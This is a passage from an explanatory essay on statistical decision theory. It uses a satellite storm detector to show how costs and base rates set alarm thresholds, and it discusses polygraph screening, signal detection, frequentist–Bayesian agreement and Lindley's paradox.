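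The level should be set so that the weakest reading that sets off the alarm has a likelihood ratio of K, which here puts it at 2.27. This differs from the previous section, where the operator compared K with h/f, the likelihood ratio of the alarm as a whole, which averages over strong and weak alarms. With the level at 1.5, h/f is about 14, which is above K, so following every alarm costs less than ignoring every alarm. But readings between 1.5 and 2.27 are too weak to act on individually, and acting on them more than doubles the total cost. With the level at 2.27, the average alarm is much stronger evidence than the weakest one, and h/f is about 66.

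Medical researchers often choose the level that maximizes the hit rate minus the false positive rate, a difference known as the *Youden index*. On the ROC curve, that level is the point where the slope is 1, so it minimizes cost only if K is 1. For the satellite, maximizing the Youden index gives a level of 1.5 and a cost of $734 million. De Paula and colleagues compared cut-offs using data on a Covid antibody. The Youden cut-off is 191 units, while the cut-off with the lowest expected cost is about 306 when K is 3, 526 when K is 9, and 1,002 when K is 27. In the last case, using the lowest-cost cut-off instead of Youden's reduces the estimated expected cost by 63%.

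K can also be far below 1. Dudley sets an exercise about a disease that 1% of people have, where a missed case costs $600,000 and a false positive costs $500. K is then 0.0825, so a result should count as positive even if it is up to 12 times as probable in a healthy person as in an ill one. The test readings are normally distributed, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in healthy people, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 in ill people. The cut-off is therefore 2.67, which flags about 9% of healthy people and 99% of ill people. Because the spreads differ, readings below −0.67 also count as positive, but hardly anyone would have one.

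A fixed false positive rate is awkward for instruments with only a few possible readings. Another of Dudley's examples has three possible outcomes, with probabilities of 80%, 5% and 15% if nothing is wrong, and 0.8%, 0.2% and 99% if something is. If the false positive rate must not exceed 5%, the second outcome is the only one that can always set off the alarm, and it catches just 0.2% of events. Sounding the alarm on a randomly chosen one in three occurrences of the third outcome instead would catch 33%, but few people would want to make a real decision that way. Using K avoids the problem, because the third outcome alone should set off the alarm whenever K is between 0.04 and 6.6. The false positive rate is then 15%, which is acceptable given those costs and that base rate.

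### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examines the same trade-off in lie detector tests of US government employees. It calculates what would happen at two alarm levels in a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies.

| | Level set to catch 80% of spies | Level set to limit false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
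| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

These figures favor the polygraph because they are based on an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, while the National Research Council found a median of 0.86 in 52 sets of laboratory data. The committee also thought that laboratory studies overestimate accuracy in the field, and that trained spies might be able to beat the test.

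The stricter level classifies over 99.5% of people correctly, but passing everybody without a test would be correct for 99.9%. Overall accuracy gives equal weight to a missed spy and a wrongly accused employee, so it's a poor guide to setting the level when the two errors do very different amounts of harm.

To choose between the levels, we can look at what each additional spy costs in false accusations. Compared with not testing anyone, the stricter level catches 2 spies and fails 39 loyal employees, or about 20 per spy. Moving to the more sensitive level catches 6 more spies and fails another 1,559 loyal employees, or about 260 per spy. So if missing a spy is less than about 20 times as bad as failing a loyal employee, neither level is worth using. Between 20 and 260 times, the stricter level is cheaper, and above 260 times the more sensitive one is. (Levels in between, which the committee's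 table leaves out, would be best for some of these ratios.)

The committee called this an "unacceptable choice" and concluded that the polygraph wasn't accurate enough to rely on for screening employees. The counts alone don't establish that, because how bad a false positive is depends on what happens to people who fail. The National Research Council noted that an agency might stall or sacrifice the careers of loyal employees, or might spend time and money investigating everyone who failed. If failing leads only to an investigation, missing a spy could well be more than 260 times as bad as a false positive. If it ends a career, I doubt that many people would accept 260 ruined careers for each additional spy caught. In line with this reasoning, the committee advised agencies that use the polygraph at all to treat a failed test only as a trigger for detailed investigation, not as a basis for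 personnel action.

### When the instrument is a person

Radar operators, radiologists and airport baggage screeners also have to decide whether a faint signal is real. *Signal detection theory* applies the mathematics above to such decisions. The Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*, a profile of one of the theory's founders, traces the idea to radar experts in the Second World War. According to Acoustics Today (2021), the theory itself came from the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan in the 1950s. Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers there on ideal detectors, and Spike Tanner applied their work to human perception. David Green and John Swets then developed it into a general theory of how people detect sensory stimuli, and published the standard textbook in 1966.

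In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) ask how an observer who receives a varying voltage for a fixed time should decide whether it is noise or a signal plus noise, and what kind of receiver would carry out that method. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the receiver should calculate the likelihood ratio of the whole voltage record, or any quantity that rises and falls with it.

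Experimenters can't directly read a human observer's internal number or see where the person has set the level, but they can work out both from the answers. Landy gives an example with 60 trials that contain a signal and 60 that don't. The observer says yes on 47 of the signal trials (78.3%) and 21 of the others (35%). If both internal distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a false positive rate of 35% puts the observer's level 0.385 above the no-signal mean, and a hit rate of 78.3% puts it 0.784 below the signal mean. The two means are therefore 1.17 apart, which measures how well this observer can detect the signal. If the observer considers both mistakes equally bad and both kinds of trial equally common, the best level is the midpoint between the means, about 0.58 above the no-signal mean. The observer's level is a little lower than that, so the observer says yes slightly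 too readily.

Experimenters can then change the proportion of signals, or the payments for right and wrong answers, and see whether the observer's level moves to the best place. According to Landy, people typically move it in the right direction but not far enough, which psychologists call *conservatism*. One possible explanation is that people misjudge the probabilities. Another is that their internal noise isn't normally distributed, in which case a smaller shift could be the best response. Landy also reports that people's levels drift within a session, and that the effects of changing the proportion of signals and the payments don't always add up as the theory predicts.

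Conservatism could be costly for the satellite operator. Someone judging storms by eye, with the same ability as the detector, should raise the level by 2.30 because storms are rare and lower it by 1.54 because missing one is expensive. A person who made only half of each adjustment would set the level at 1.88, which would cost about $430 million instead of the $349 million with full adjustments. A person who adjusted fully for rarity but only halfway for the cost of a missed storm would set it at about 3.03, miss half of the storms, and lose about $526 million. These observers are imaginary, but the calculations show that the loss depends on which adjustment people underdo.

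According to Landy, baggage screeners and radiologists face the same difficulty. Bombs and tumors are rare, which favors a high alarm level, but missing one can be disastrous, which favors a low one. Citing Wolfe and colleagues (2007), Landy concludes that people are poorly equipped to choose the best level when the base rate is far from 50%.

The decision rule treats h and f as fixed properties of the instrument. That's reasonable for a machine with a fixed level that is used on the same kinds of cases, but often not for a person, whose level can depend on how often targets turn up. Even an observer who set the level perfectly would miss a larger share of storms if storms became rarer. If they came one day in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the best level would rise from 2.27 to about 3.03, and the share missed from 23% to 51%. If half of all days had storms, the best level would be close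 to 0, and the observer would miss almost no storms but raise false alarms on about half of the quiet days.

A hit rate from a laboratory study, where typically half the trials contain a target, may not apply to a job where one case in a thousand does. The error rates should come from actual working conditions, or from a trial with a similar base rate. Another option is to ask people for a confidence rating instead of a yes or no. Landy explains that a five-point rating scale gives four points on a person's ROC curve, because an experimenter can set the threshold for a yes between any two neighboring ratings. An employer could likewise collect ratings and set the threshold, rather than leaving that choice to each screener.

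### How precisely can data locate the best level?

The operator's example assumes somebody knows the exact shape of both curves. In practice, people estimate them from past readings, and few of those come from rare events such as storms, since ten years of daily records contain only about four.

de Paula and colleagues tested how well their method finds the cheapest cut-off by simulating 2,000 samples for each of several settings. In a fairly easy setting, the locations of the healthy and ill distributions are 2 units apart. With 200 people, the 95% confidence interval for the cut-off was about 0.25 units wide on average, and with 1,000 people it was about 0.11. In the hardest setting, where the locations are only 1 unit apart and extreme readings are more common, the widths were 0.41 and 0.17. Half the people in each sample were ill and the researchers fitted the correct type of curve, so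 real studies of rare diseases would usually do worse.

The choice of method can matter more than the sampling error. For one of the four Covid antibodies that de Paula and colleagues analyzed, they estimated the Youden cut-off from the same data in two ways. Fitting smooth curves to the two groups gave 211 units, while counting the errors at each possible cut-off gave 468. For the cheapest cut-off, which takes the costs and the base rate into account, they reported a value of 342 and a 95% confidence interval from 339 to 346. That interval only measures the uncertainty if the fitted curves have the right shape. (Their conclusion states that the cheapest cut-off was above both Youden estimates for all four antibodies, but their own figures for this one contradict that.)

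Choosing a cut-off to maximize a general accuracy score works less well when events are rare. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) drew 500 random resamples of its data at each of several base rates, down to one event in a thousand. The cut-offs that maximized common scores rose as events became rarer. Those that maximized one such score, F1, which combines the hit rate with the share of alarms that are true, varied by more than 0.55. Many were above 0.70, which the paper describes as implausible for screening credit risks.

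The error rates reported at a fitted cut-off are also uncertain. In *Semiparametric Joint Inference for Sensitivity and Specificity at the Youden-Optimal Cut-Off*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that the estimated hit rate and false positive rate depend on the same estimated cut-off, so the errors in the two estimates are related. They recommend a joint confidence region for the two rates.

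A small error in the alarm level often costs little, because near the cheapest level the savings from a slight change almost cancel the losses. Suppose the operator knows everything except the mean storm reading, and estimates it from four storms. The estimate will typically be off by about 0.5. If it is 2.5 instead of the true mean of 3, the operator will set the level at 2.17 and pay about $353 million per 100,000 days. If it is 3.5, the operator will set the level at 2.41 and pay about $357 million. Both costs are within 3% of the minimum.

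The operator would find it harder to check whether the detector is as good as it seems. With so many quiet days, ten years of records at a level of 2.27 would contain about 42 false alarms, enough to estimate f reasonably well. But if the detector caught three of the four storms, the 95% confidence interval for its hit rate would run from about 19% to 99%. The operator could learn much more by pooling storm readings with other owners of the same model.

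## Why do a frequentist and a Bayesian reach the same decision?

Suppose the satellite operator asks a frequentist and a Bayesian what to do about the first storm detector, which catches 95% of storms and sounds on 2% of quiet days. Both accept the recorded base rate of one storm in a thousand days and the operator's costs.

Before any alarm sounds, the frequentist looks for the policy with the lowest long-run cost, which is to follow the detector, at $249.8 million per 100,000 days. To turn this into a significance test, the frequentist needs a *significance level* (α), the highest false positive rate the test may have. With this hit rate, base rate and pair of costs, acting on an alarm saves money on average as long as the false positive rate is below about 9.5%, so the frequentist sets α there. An alarm has a p-value of 2%, which is below α, so the operator switches off.

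The Bayesian decides after seeing the reading. If the alarm sounds, the posterior probability of a storm is 4.5%, which is above the break-even probability of 0.99%, so the operator switches off.

| | Frequentist | Bayesian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the work | Before the reading | After the reading |
| Compares | Long-run costs of whole policies | Expected costs of today's two actions |
| Threshold | α = 9.5% | Break-even probability = 0.99% |
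| Alarm | p-value 2%, below α: switch off | Posterior 4.5%, above break-even: switch off |
| No alarm | p-value 100%, above α: leave on | Posterior 0.005%, below break-even: leave on |

(Silence has a p-value of 100% because every possible reading is at least as extreme as silence.)

The percentages look unrelated because the two advisers use the same information at different steps. The frequentist uses the hit rate, the base rate and the costs to set α, so the p-value only has to account for the false positive rate. The Bayesian uses only the costs to set the threshold, and uses the hit rate, the base rate and the false positive rate to calculate the posterior.

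### Adding up the same four numbers

The agreement isn't a coincidence of these figures. Each combination of a reading and an action adds a certain amount to the operator's average daily cost:

| | Switch off | Leave on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | $1,998 | $9,500 |
| No alarm | $97,902 | $500 |

For example, a storm with an alarm has a probability of 0.001 × 0.95, and leaving the satellite on then costs $10 million, so the expected cost is $9,500. A policy's expected cost is the sum of one figure from each row. Following the detector costs $1,998 + $500 = $2,498 a day. The choice in one row doesn't affect the other, so the cheapest policy uses the lower figure in each.

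After an alarm, the Bayesian looks only at the top row and divides both figures by the probability of an alarm, which gives the $95,000 and $454,000 from before. The division doesn't change which is smaller, so the Bayesian picks the same action as the frequentist.

The proof is the same for any number of readings. As before, let p₁(x) be the probability of a reading x in a storm and p₀(x) its probability on a quiet day. In the sum for a policy's expected cost, each reading x contributes

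- (1 − r)·p₀(x)·C_FP if the policy is to act at x, or
- r·p₁(x)·C_FN if it is not.

Picking the smaller term at every x minimizes the sum. The Bayesian divides both terms by the overall probability of x, gets (1 − p)·C_FP and p·C_FN, and picks the smaller. If the two terms are equal, either action will do.

Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, proves this for any finite number of actions and calls the result "astounding" because it makes an apparently intractable problem simple. A detector with 20 possible readings allows 2²⁰ policies, just over a million, but finding the one with the lowest long-run loss takes only 20 comparisons. Economists call this result the dynamic consistency of Bayesian decisions, meaning that a plan made in advance still looks right once the data arrive. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) states it for continuous readings, where the sum becomes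 an integral and the two methods must agree at "almost every" reading. Any exceptions have a total probability of zero, so they don't affect the long-run loss.

The two advisers can also reach the same expected cost by averaging in different orders. The frequentist can average over readings first. Following the detector then costs $500,000 on an average storm day and $2,000 on an average quiet day, and weighting these by the base rate gives $2,498. The Bayesian averages first over whether there is a storm. Following the detector then costs about $95,000 on an average alarm day and $511 on an average day without one, and weighting these by how often alarms come also gives $2,498.

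In terms borrowed from game theory, choosing a whole policy in advance is the *normal form* of the analysis, and choosing an action for the reading at hand is the *extensive form*. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer brought these terms into statistics in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued 2000). In Fienberg's interview *The Early Statistical Years* (2008), Raiffa recalled rejecting as "nonsense" the doctrine that one must decide what to do about all the results that didn't occur before deciding what to do about the one that did. The operator doesn't need to plan for silence before responding to an alarm, but doing so is harmless because the bottom row of the table can't change the best choice in the top one.

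Filling in that table doesn't require Bayes' theorem. The Hacker News comment that gave the decision rule with the wrong error rate was right about this, and called the calculation basic actuarial science or decision theory. But the calculation needs a base rate, which here is a recorded frequency.

### What the proof assumes

The advisers agree because they use the same base rate, error rates and costs, and every figure in the table is a product of all three. A Bayesian who thought storms came one day in 10,000 would ignore the alarm, because the $9,500 in the table would fall to $950, less than the cost of switching off. Two frequentists with different storm records could disagree in the same way.

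The frequentist and the Bayesian also have to respond to the same reading. Suppose the cheaper detector, the one that gives a number, has its alarm set at 1.5 and reads 1.8. The frequentist hears only the alarm, which is strong enough evidence on average to justify switching the satellite off. The Bayesian sees the 1.8 on the dial, which is too weak to act on, and leaves the satellite on. They would agree if the frequentist could also see the dial.

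The proof also assumes two fully specified hypotheses, so that p₁(x) and p₀(x) each have one known value at every reading. Suppose the detector caught 99% of strong storms but only 60% of weak ones. The operator couldn't fill in the "Leave on" column without knowing what fraction of storms are strong. If half are, the hit rate is 79.5%, and the proof works as before. Rougier's version covers any number of possible states, as long as each has a prior probability. Without those probabilities, a frequentist could still report a hit rate for each strength of storm, but couldn't calculate a single expected cost for each policy.

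Someone in pav3l's thread objected that picking the best point on an ROC curve is no use if the classifier behind it is bad, and asked why a classifier based on a hypothesis test should be good. Fully specifying both hypotheses also answers this objection, because the Neyman–Pearson lemma then shows that ranking readings by their likelihood ratio gives the best possible curve. The Bayesian uses the same ratio to update the odds, so the frequentist and the Bayesian rank the readings in the same order. With several possible alternatives, there may be no single best test, and the objection has more force.

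The third assumption is that both advisers want the lowest *expected* cost. An expected cost is a sum, and the proof minimizes it one term at a time. Other criteria can't be split up this way. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, mentions judging policies by a quantile of their results instead of the average. For example, the operator might want to minimize the daily cost that is exceeded on only one day in a hundred.

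- In advance, never acting looks best. Storms come on only 0.1% of days, so the 99th percentile of the daily cost is zero. If the operator follows the detector, false alarms cost $100,000 on 2% of days, so the 99th percentile is $100,000.
- After an alarm, switching off looks best. Leaving the satellite on now has a 4.5% chance of costing $10 million, so the 99th percentile is $10 million, against $100,000 for switching off.

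With this criterion, the decision depends on whether the operator makes it before or after the reading. An operator with the same figures and goal throughout would plan to ignore alarms and then want to act on the first one.

Lastly, the operator must be free to choose an action for each reading separately. Suppose a contract allowed the satellite to be off on at most 1% of days on average. Alarms occur on about 2.1% of days, so the best permitted policy would be to switch off for a random 48% of them, at a cost of about $642 million per 100,000 days. A Bayesian who considered only today's alarm would switch off every time and break the contract. Each day off uses up part of the allowance, so the Bayesian would also have to plan for later alarms.

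### Neyman and Pearson's rules of behaviour

The frequentist's method of choosing a policy in advance resembles what Neyman and Pearson proposed in 1933, in the paper that contains their lemma. They wrote that no test based on probability could by itself provide valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis was true or false. They looked instead for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep people from being wrong too often in the long run. As an example, they gave a rule for rejecting a hypothesis whenever a measured quantity exceeds a fixed level, and the operator's alarm level is a rule of this kind.

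Their rules don't include a price for each mistake. They left the balance between the two errors to the investigator, but their mathematics has a place for it. To find the best set of readings to count as positive, they minimized

f − k·h

where k is a constant that depends on the false positive rate the investigator has chosen. The expected cost of a policy that acts on positive readings can be written in nearly the same form:

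r·C_FN + (1 − r)·C_FP·(f − h/K)

Only the last bracket depends on the alarm level, so minimizing the expected cost is the same as minimizing Neyman and Pearson's expression with k = 1/K. For the cheaper detector, k is about 0.1, which puts the level at 2.27 and the false positive rate at 1.2%. An investigator who chose α = 1.2% directly would get the same test. So a frequentist can account for the costs and the base rate when choosing α.

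Neyman and Pearson also remarked that, when one test is best against every alternative, even knowing the alternatives' prior probabilities precisely couldn't improve it. This is true for a fixed α, but the operator still needs the base rate to choose α.

Neyman and Pearson knew that mistakes cost money. In a companion paper, *The testing of statistical hypotheses in relation to probabilities a priori* (1933), they asked what a statistician could conclude whatever the prior probabilities were. In a footnote, they mention routine testing, such as the inspection of samples in factories, where errors of judgement lead to "waste of energy or financial loss".

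Abraham Wald later built a general theory that included losses from the start. As Manski describes it, Wald studied functions that assign an action to every possible set of data, and judged them as procedures chosen before seeing the data, so Manski classes the theory as frequentist. Using such a procedure doesn't require any conclusion about what is true, so the operator could follow one for years without forming an opinion about whether there was a storm on a given day.

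The proof above concerns only actions, so it doesn't show what a scientist should conclude from a test. Some frequentists want tests to guide conclusions too. Mayo (1992) argues that Pearson's view differed from the usual picture of tests as routines for accepting and rejecting hypotheses, and that it included learning from experiments, for instance by distinguishing genuine effects from spurious ones.

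### Does either method have a monopoly?

With the corrected formula and the assumptions above, a frequentist and a Bayesian with the same inputs will switch the satellite off on the same days. The Hacker News commenter was therefore right, here, to doubt that "any technique has a monopoly on the correct answer".

In the comment, the frequentist uses the costs and the base rate to set α so as to control the *false discovery rate*, the share of positive readings that are false. But this gives the right answer only if the costs determine the permitted share. For the satellite, they set the 99.0% limit derived earlier, and the detector's 95.5% is within it. With a conventional-sounding limit of 5%, the operator could tolerate only 5 false alarms for every 95 true ones. The detector produces 1,998 for every 95, so the operator would have to ignore it, and would pay $1,000 million per 100,000 days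 instead of $249.8 million.

Even a 99% limit on the share of false alarms can set the wrong alarm level if the frequentist applies it to all alarms together. With the cheaper detector, lowering the alarm level to about 1.31 makes 99% of alarms false. Following the detector then costs $1,000 million, the same as never switching off, because the losses from weak alarms cancel out the savings from strong ones. As with K, the limit should apply to the weakest reading that sets off the alarm. At 2.27, the level with the lowest cost, about 94% of all alarms are false, but 99% of the weakest ones are. Statisticians call the share of false positives at a single reading the *local* false discovery rate, and it equals 1 minus the Bayesian's posterior probability of the event.

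One participant in the thread claimed that anyone using a frequentist method is using a prior without knowing which one. The original commenter disagreed, citing confidence intervals, whose guarantee holds for every possible value of the unknown quantity and so doesn't depend on a prior.

For choices between actions, though, a theorem of Wald's gives the claim some support. One policy *dominates* another if its expected loss is no higher in any possible state and lower in at least one. Rougier explains that frequentists, who are averse to priors, narrow their options by discarding dominated policies. When the number of possible states is finite, Wald's theorem shows that the remaining policies are exactly those that minimize expected loss under some prior that gives every state a positive probability.

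In the satellite example, switching off only when the detector is silent costs an average of $9.5 million on a storm day and $98,000 on a quiet day. Following the detector costs an average of $500,000 and $2,000, so it dominates that policy. The other three policies, including following the detector, are undominated, and each is the cheapest over one of the ranges of base rates worked out earlier. A frequentist who picks one of these three without mentioning a base rate therefore acts as a Bayesian with a base rate in the corresponding range would. The theorem doesn't show that the frequentist believes the base rate is in that range, or that it is.

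### Can they also report the same chance of error?

Even when the two advisers agree about switching off, they describe the alarm differently. The frequentist reports a false positive rate of 2%, and the Bayesian reports a 95.5% chance that this alarm is false. In *A Unified Conditional Frequentist and Bayesian Test*, Berger, Brown and Wolpert (1994) proved that a frequentist can report the Bayesian's figure too, at least when choosing between two fully specified hypotheses. In a follow-up, *Unified Frequentist and Bayesian Testing of a Precise Hypothesis*, Berger, Boukai and Wang (1997) point out that the Bayesian and frequentist reporting the same figure was the surprising part, since matching decisions are not so uncommon.

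Their method starts from a weakness of ordinary error rates. Wolpert's *Testing Simple Hypotheses* gives an example with four measurements from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of either −1 or +1. The test rejects a mean of −1 if the average of the measurements is above 0, which gives it a false positive rate of about 2.3%. An average of 0.1 barely favors +1, while an average of 1.0 favors it overwhelmingly, but the frequentist reports the same error rate for both.

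A *conditional frequentist* groups possible results by how strong the evidence is, for or against, so that it is about equally strong within each group, and then reports how often the test is wrong within the group containing the actual result. In Wolpert's example, each group contains the results at the same distance from 0. If the mean is really −1 and the average is 0.1 away from 0, it will be on the wrong side 31% of the time, so a conditional frequentist who sees an average of 0.1 reports a 31% chance of error. For an average of 1.0, the chance is about 0.03%. A Bayesian who began with even odds would report the same two numbers as posterior probabilities.

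When the prior odds aren't even, the groups have to change. Wolpert's general method pairs each reading that justifies acting with one that doesn't, and uses the prior odds to choose the pairs. On the cheaper storm detector, a reading of 2.5 is paired with one of about −3.2. When a quiet day produces one of those two readings, it is 2.5 about 98% of the time. A conditional frequentist who sees 2.5 therefore switches the satellite off and reports a 98% chance of error, and the Bayesian calculates the same 98% chance that there is no storm. A 98% chance of error is strange to report alongside a "significant" result, but Wolpert shows that the costs set a ceiling on the reported error when a test rejects, and for the satellite that ceiling is 99.0%. The frequentist's report still depends on the base rate, because the base rate determines the pairs.

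Matching the Bayesian's figures can also require a range of readings at which the test makes no decision. Berger and colleagues describe this in the 1997 paper as the "price" of the agreement, and find that the range is usually small when the prior odds are even. In Wolpert's symmetrical example there is no such range. For rare storms it is enormous. Applying Wolpert's formulas to the cheaper detector, the test would switch off above 2.27 and conclude that there is no storm only below about −3.17. Almost 99% of days fall in between. (The original proof also requires readings on a continuous scale, so it doesn't directly cover a yes-or-no alarm. Dass, in *Unified Bayesian and conditional frequentist testing procedures*, extended the method to discrete readings.)

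On those days, Wolpert recommends deferring judgement, which a scientist can often do. The operator can't, because the satellite has to be either on or off. Although the conditional test is inconclusive, the Bayesian's calculation and the frequentist's cheapest policy both favor leaving the satellite on.

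## What goes wrong when the significance level is always 5 per cent?

A frequentist can work out the significance level from the base rate and how harmful each kind of error would be, but most researchers don't. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) point out in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* that many fields in effect require α = 5% for publication, whatever the hypothesis.

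Suppose the satellite operator follows this convention with the cheaper detector, whose readings average 0 on quiet days and 3 in storms. A false positive rate of 5% puts the alarm level at 1.64. Over 100,000 days, the operator misses about 9 storms and switches off on 4,995 quiet days, at a total cost of $587 million. An alarm level of 2.27 would bring the cost down to its minimum, $349 million.

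Suppose the operator buys an improved detector, whose storm readings average 5. The cheapest level is 2.96, which misses about 2 storms, gives about 150 false alarms and costs $36 million. But the 5% rule leaves the level at 1.64, because it depends only on the readings on quiet days. The operator then catches practically every storm but still switches off on 4,995 quiet days, at a total cost of $500 million. The improvement could have cut costs by 90%, but under the 5% rule it cuts them by only 15%.

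| Mean reading in a storm | Best α | Cost at best α | Cost at α = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25% | $990 million | $1,240 million |
| 2 | 1.6% | $717 million | $861 million |
| 3 | 1.2% | $349 million | $587 million |
| 4 | 0.50% | $127 million | $509 million |
| 5 | 0.15% | $36 million | $500 million |

Never switching off costs $1,000 million, so with the weakest of these detectors the 5% rule is worse than having no detector.

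The best α rises and then falls as the detector improves. With a very weak detector, hardly any reading is worth acting on. A somewhat better detector gives more readings worth acting on. Once the curves for quiet days and storms are far apart, the operator can set the threshold well above the quiet-day readings without missing many storms. Kaivanto and Steel find the same pattern in the best false positive rate whenever K is above 1.

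### The Lindley–Savage argument

Leonard Savage and Dennis Lindley, both Bayesians, argued that anyone who chooses consistently between tests is already trading off the two kinds of error at one fixed rate. Birnbaum (1977) criticizes their argument in *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory* and sets out a formal version of it in an appendix.

Describe each test by its false positive rate and its false negative rate, (f, m). The argument has two assumptions.

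- There are at least two different pairs between which you are indifferent, such as (0, 10%) and (10%, 0).
- If you are indifferent between two tests, you remain indifferent when a coin toss might replace either of them with the same other test. The coin can have any bias.

The assumption that some pairs are equally good is hard to object to. Everyone prefers (0, 0) to (0, 10%), and (0, 10%) to (10%, 10%). If we gradually worsen (0, 0) until it becomes (10%, 10%), at some point it should be exactly as good as (0, 10%), unless your preferences change abruptly.

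The rest is geometry, on a graph with f on one axis and m on the other.

1. If a coin decides between two tests, the error rates of the whole plan are weighted averages of theirs. The plan is therefore on the straight line between the two tests.
2. Let P and P′ be two tests between which you are indifferent. By the coin-toss assumption, you are also indifferent between them and every point on the line joining them.
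3. Take any other test, R. Mix P with R, and mix P′ with R in the same proportions. You must be indifferent between the two mixtures, and the line joining them is parallel to the line from P to P′.
4. By changing R and the bias of the coin, we can reach every possible pair of error rates. Your lines of indifference are therefore all straight and parallel.

Parallel lines like these mean that you are minimizing w·f + m for a single weight, w. Dividing the expected cost of following an instrument by r·C_FN gives K·f + m, so w corresponds to K. You therefore choose as a Bayesian with K = w would, whether or not you wanted to be one, as Savage pointed out.

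The argument gives only the weight, which could be the same for someone who thinks storms are rare but disastrous and someone who thinks they are common but mild. It also doesn't show that the weight is right for the operator's actual storms and costs.

The weight implied by the 5% rule depends on the detector. An alarm level minimizes w·f + m only if the likelihood ratio at that level equals w. At the 5% rule's alarm level of 1.64, the likelihood ratio is about 1.5 on the cheaper detector and 0.014 on the improved one. An operator who switches to the improved detector therefore goes from acting as if K were 1.5 to acting as if it were 0.014, although it is 9.99 throughout. With the operator's costs, K would be 1.5 if storms came on one day in 155, and 0.014 if they came on 42% of days.

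### Two satellites and a coin

Weighing false alarms against missed storms differently for each detector can lead to more of both. Suppose the operator runs two equally valuable satellites, one with each detector, for 100,000 days. Instead of using the 5% rule, the operator could set each alarm halfway between that detector's quiet and storm means, at 1.5 and 2.5.

| | False alarms | Storm days left on |
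| --- | --- | --- |
| Both detectors at α = 5% | 9,990 | 8.8 |
| Both alarms at the halfway level | 7,294 | 7.3 |

The halfway levels give fewer false alarms and fewer missed storms, so they are cheaper whatever the base rate and the two costs are. A frequentist who refuses to use any prior probability still has a reason to prefer them. (With the base rate and costs given earlier, the best levels are cheaper again.)

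Bayesians more often make this point with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that someone would accept individually but that together lose money whatever happens. Preferences that allow one are called *incoherent*. In *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane measured how incoherent a bookmaker is by dividing the guaranteed loss by the amount staked. In *A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed-Level Testing* (2002), they applied a measure of this kind to people who test every hypothesis at the same level, to distinguish slight from gross incoherence.

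Malinsky (2015), in *Hypothesis Testing, “Dutch Book” Arguments, and Risk*, doubts that this should persuade a scientist who isn't already a Bayesian. Scientists don't take bets on their tests, and the theorem involves multiplying each trade by a number that has no clear meaning in a laboratory, where nobody can run a test 2.7 times on the same data. But Malinsky thinks a consequence of the theorem should persuade them. If a scientist tests at 5% with two different sample sizes, some other pair of tests has a lower total expected loss whether or not the null hypothesis is true. The two satellites are an example, since a better detector separates the hypotheses more clearly, as a larger sample does.

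The remedy is to lower α as the sample grows. A stricter level has the same fault if it stays fixed. Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only at "five sigma", an α of about 3 in 10 million, however much data they have. Malinsky argues that they could do better by adjusting the level to the amount of data, and that they could do so without prior probabilities.

In 1958 the statistician David Cox described a related puzzle in which a coin toss determines which of two instruments takes a measurement, and one is much more precise than the other. An operator of the two storm detectors who wants an overall false positive rate of 5% could set each detector's rate to 5%, but setting the cheaper one to 9.2% and the improved one to 0.8% gives the same overall rate and reduces the average miss rate from 4.4% to 2.6%.

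A problem arises when the cheaper detector sounds. The procedure as a whole has a false positive rate of 5%, but everybody knows that the coin selected the cheaper detector, which gives a false alarm on 9.2% of quiet days. It seems odd to quote 5% just because the coin might have selected the other detector. Many statisticians conclude that the strength of evidence should depend only on the instrument actually used, but Malinsky notes that this principle is still disputed.

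The alarm level should be 2.27 on the cheaper detector and 2.96 on the improved one, because K is the same whichever way the coin lands. The operator can set these levels without settling the dispute.

### Lindley's paradox

A reading of 1.7 on the improved detector has a p-value of 4.5%, so it is significant at the 5% level. But it is also 55 times more probable on a quiet day than in a storm. The p-value measures only how unusual the reading is for a quiet day, and does not take into account that it would be far more unusual in a storm.

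In 1957 Lindley showed that a similar conflict arises when the alternative isn't a single value. Suppose a coin lands heads 500,980 times in a million tosses. A fair coin would give a result at least this far from half about 5% of the time. But a Bayesian who starts with a 50% probability that the coin is exactly fair, and spreads the rest evenly over every other possible rate of heads, ends up 99% sure that it is fair, because nearly all the other rates would have given a count much further from 500,980. With 60 heads in 100 tosses, the p-value is about the same, but the Bayesian is only 52% sure that the coin is fair.

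*Testing a Point Null Hypothesis* (Berger and Sellke, 1987) warns more generally that a small p-value isn't necessarily strong evidence against a point hypothesis like this one. A frequentist can fairly reply that the 99% depends on how the Bayesian spread the prior. If the only alternative were a coin that lands heads 50.098% of the time, the same tosses would favor it over a fair coin by about 7 to 1. That reply doesn't apply to the improved detector, because the storm curve is given and nobody has to choose a prior over different kinds of storm.

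### Deciding to act and deciding that something is true

Birnbaum accepted that the Lindley–Savage assumptions suit actions, such as a manufacturer's decision to put a batch of lamps on the market. But when a geneticist "rejects" a hypothesis in a journal, the word describes the strength of the evidence. Birnbaum distinguished deciding *to* do something from deciding *that* something is true or well supported.

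A geneticist wants to know whether a gene is on chromosome 1 or chromosome 2, and has strong but not conclusive evidence about the related genes. Birnbaum would be indifferent here between tests with error rates of (10%, 0) and (0, 10%), but would prefer a test with (5%, 5%) to both. A fair coin toss between the first two tests also has error rates of 5% and 5%, so this preference violates the coin-toss assumption.

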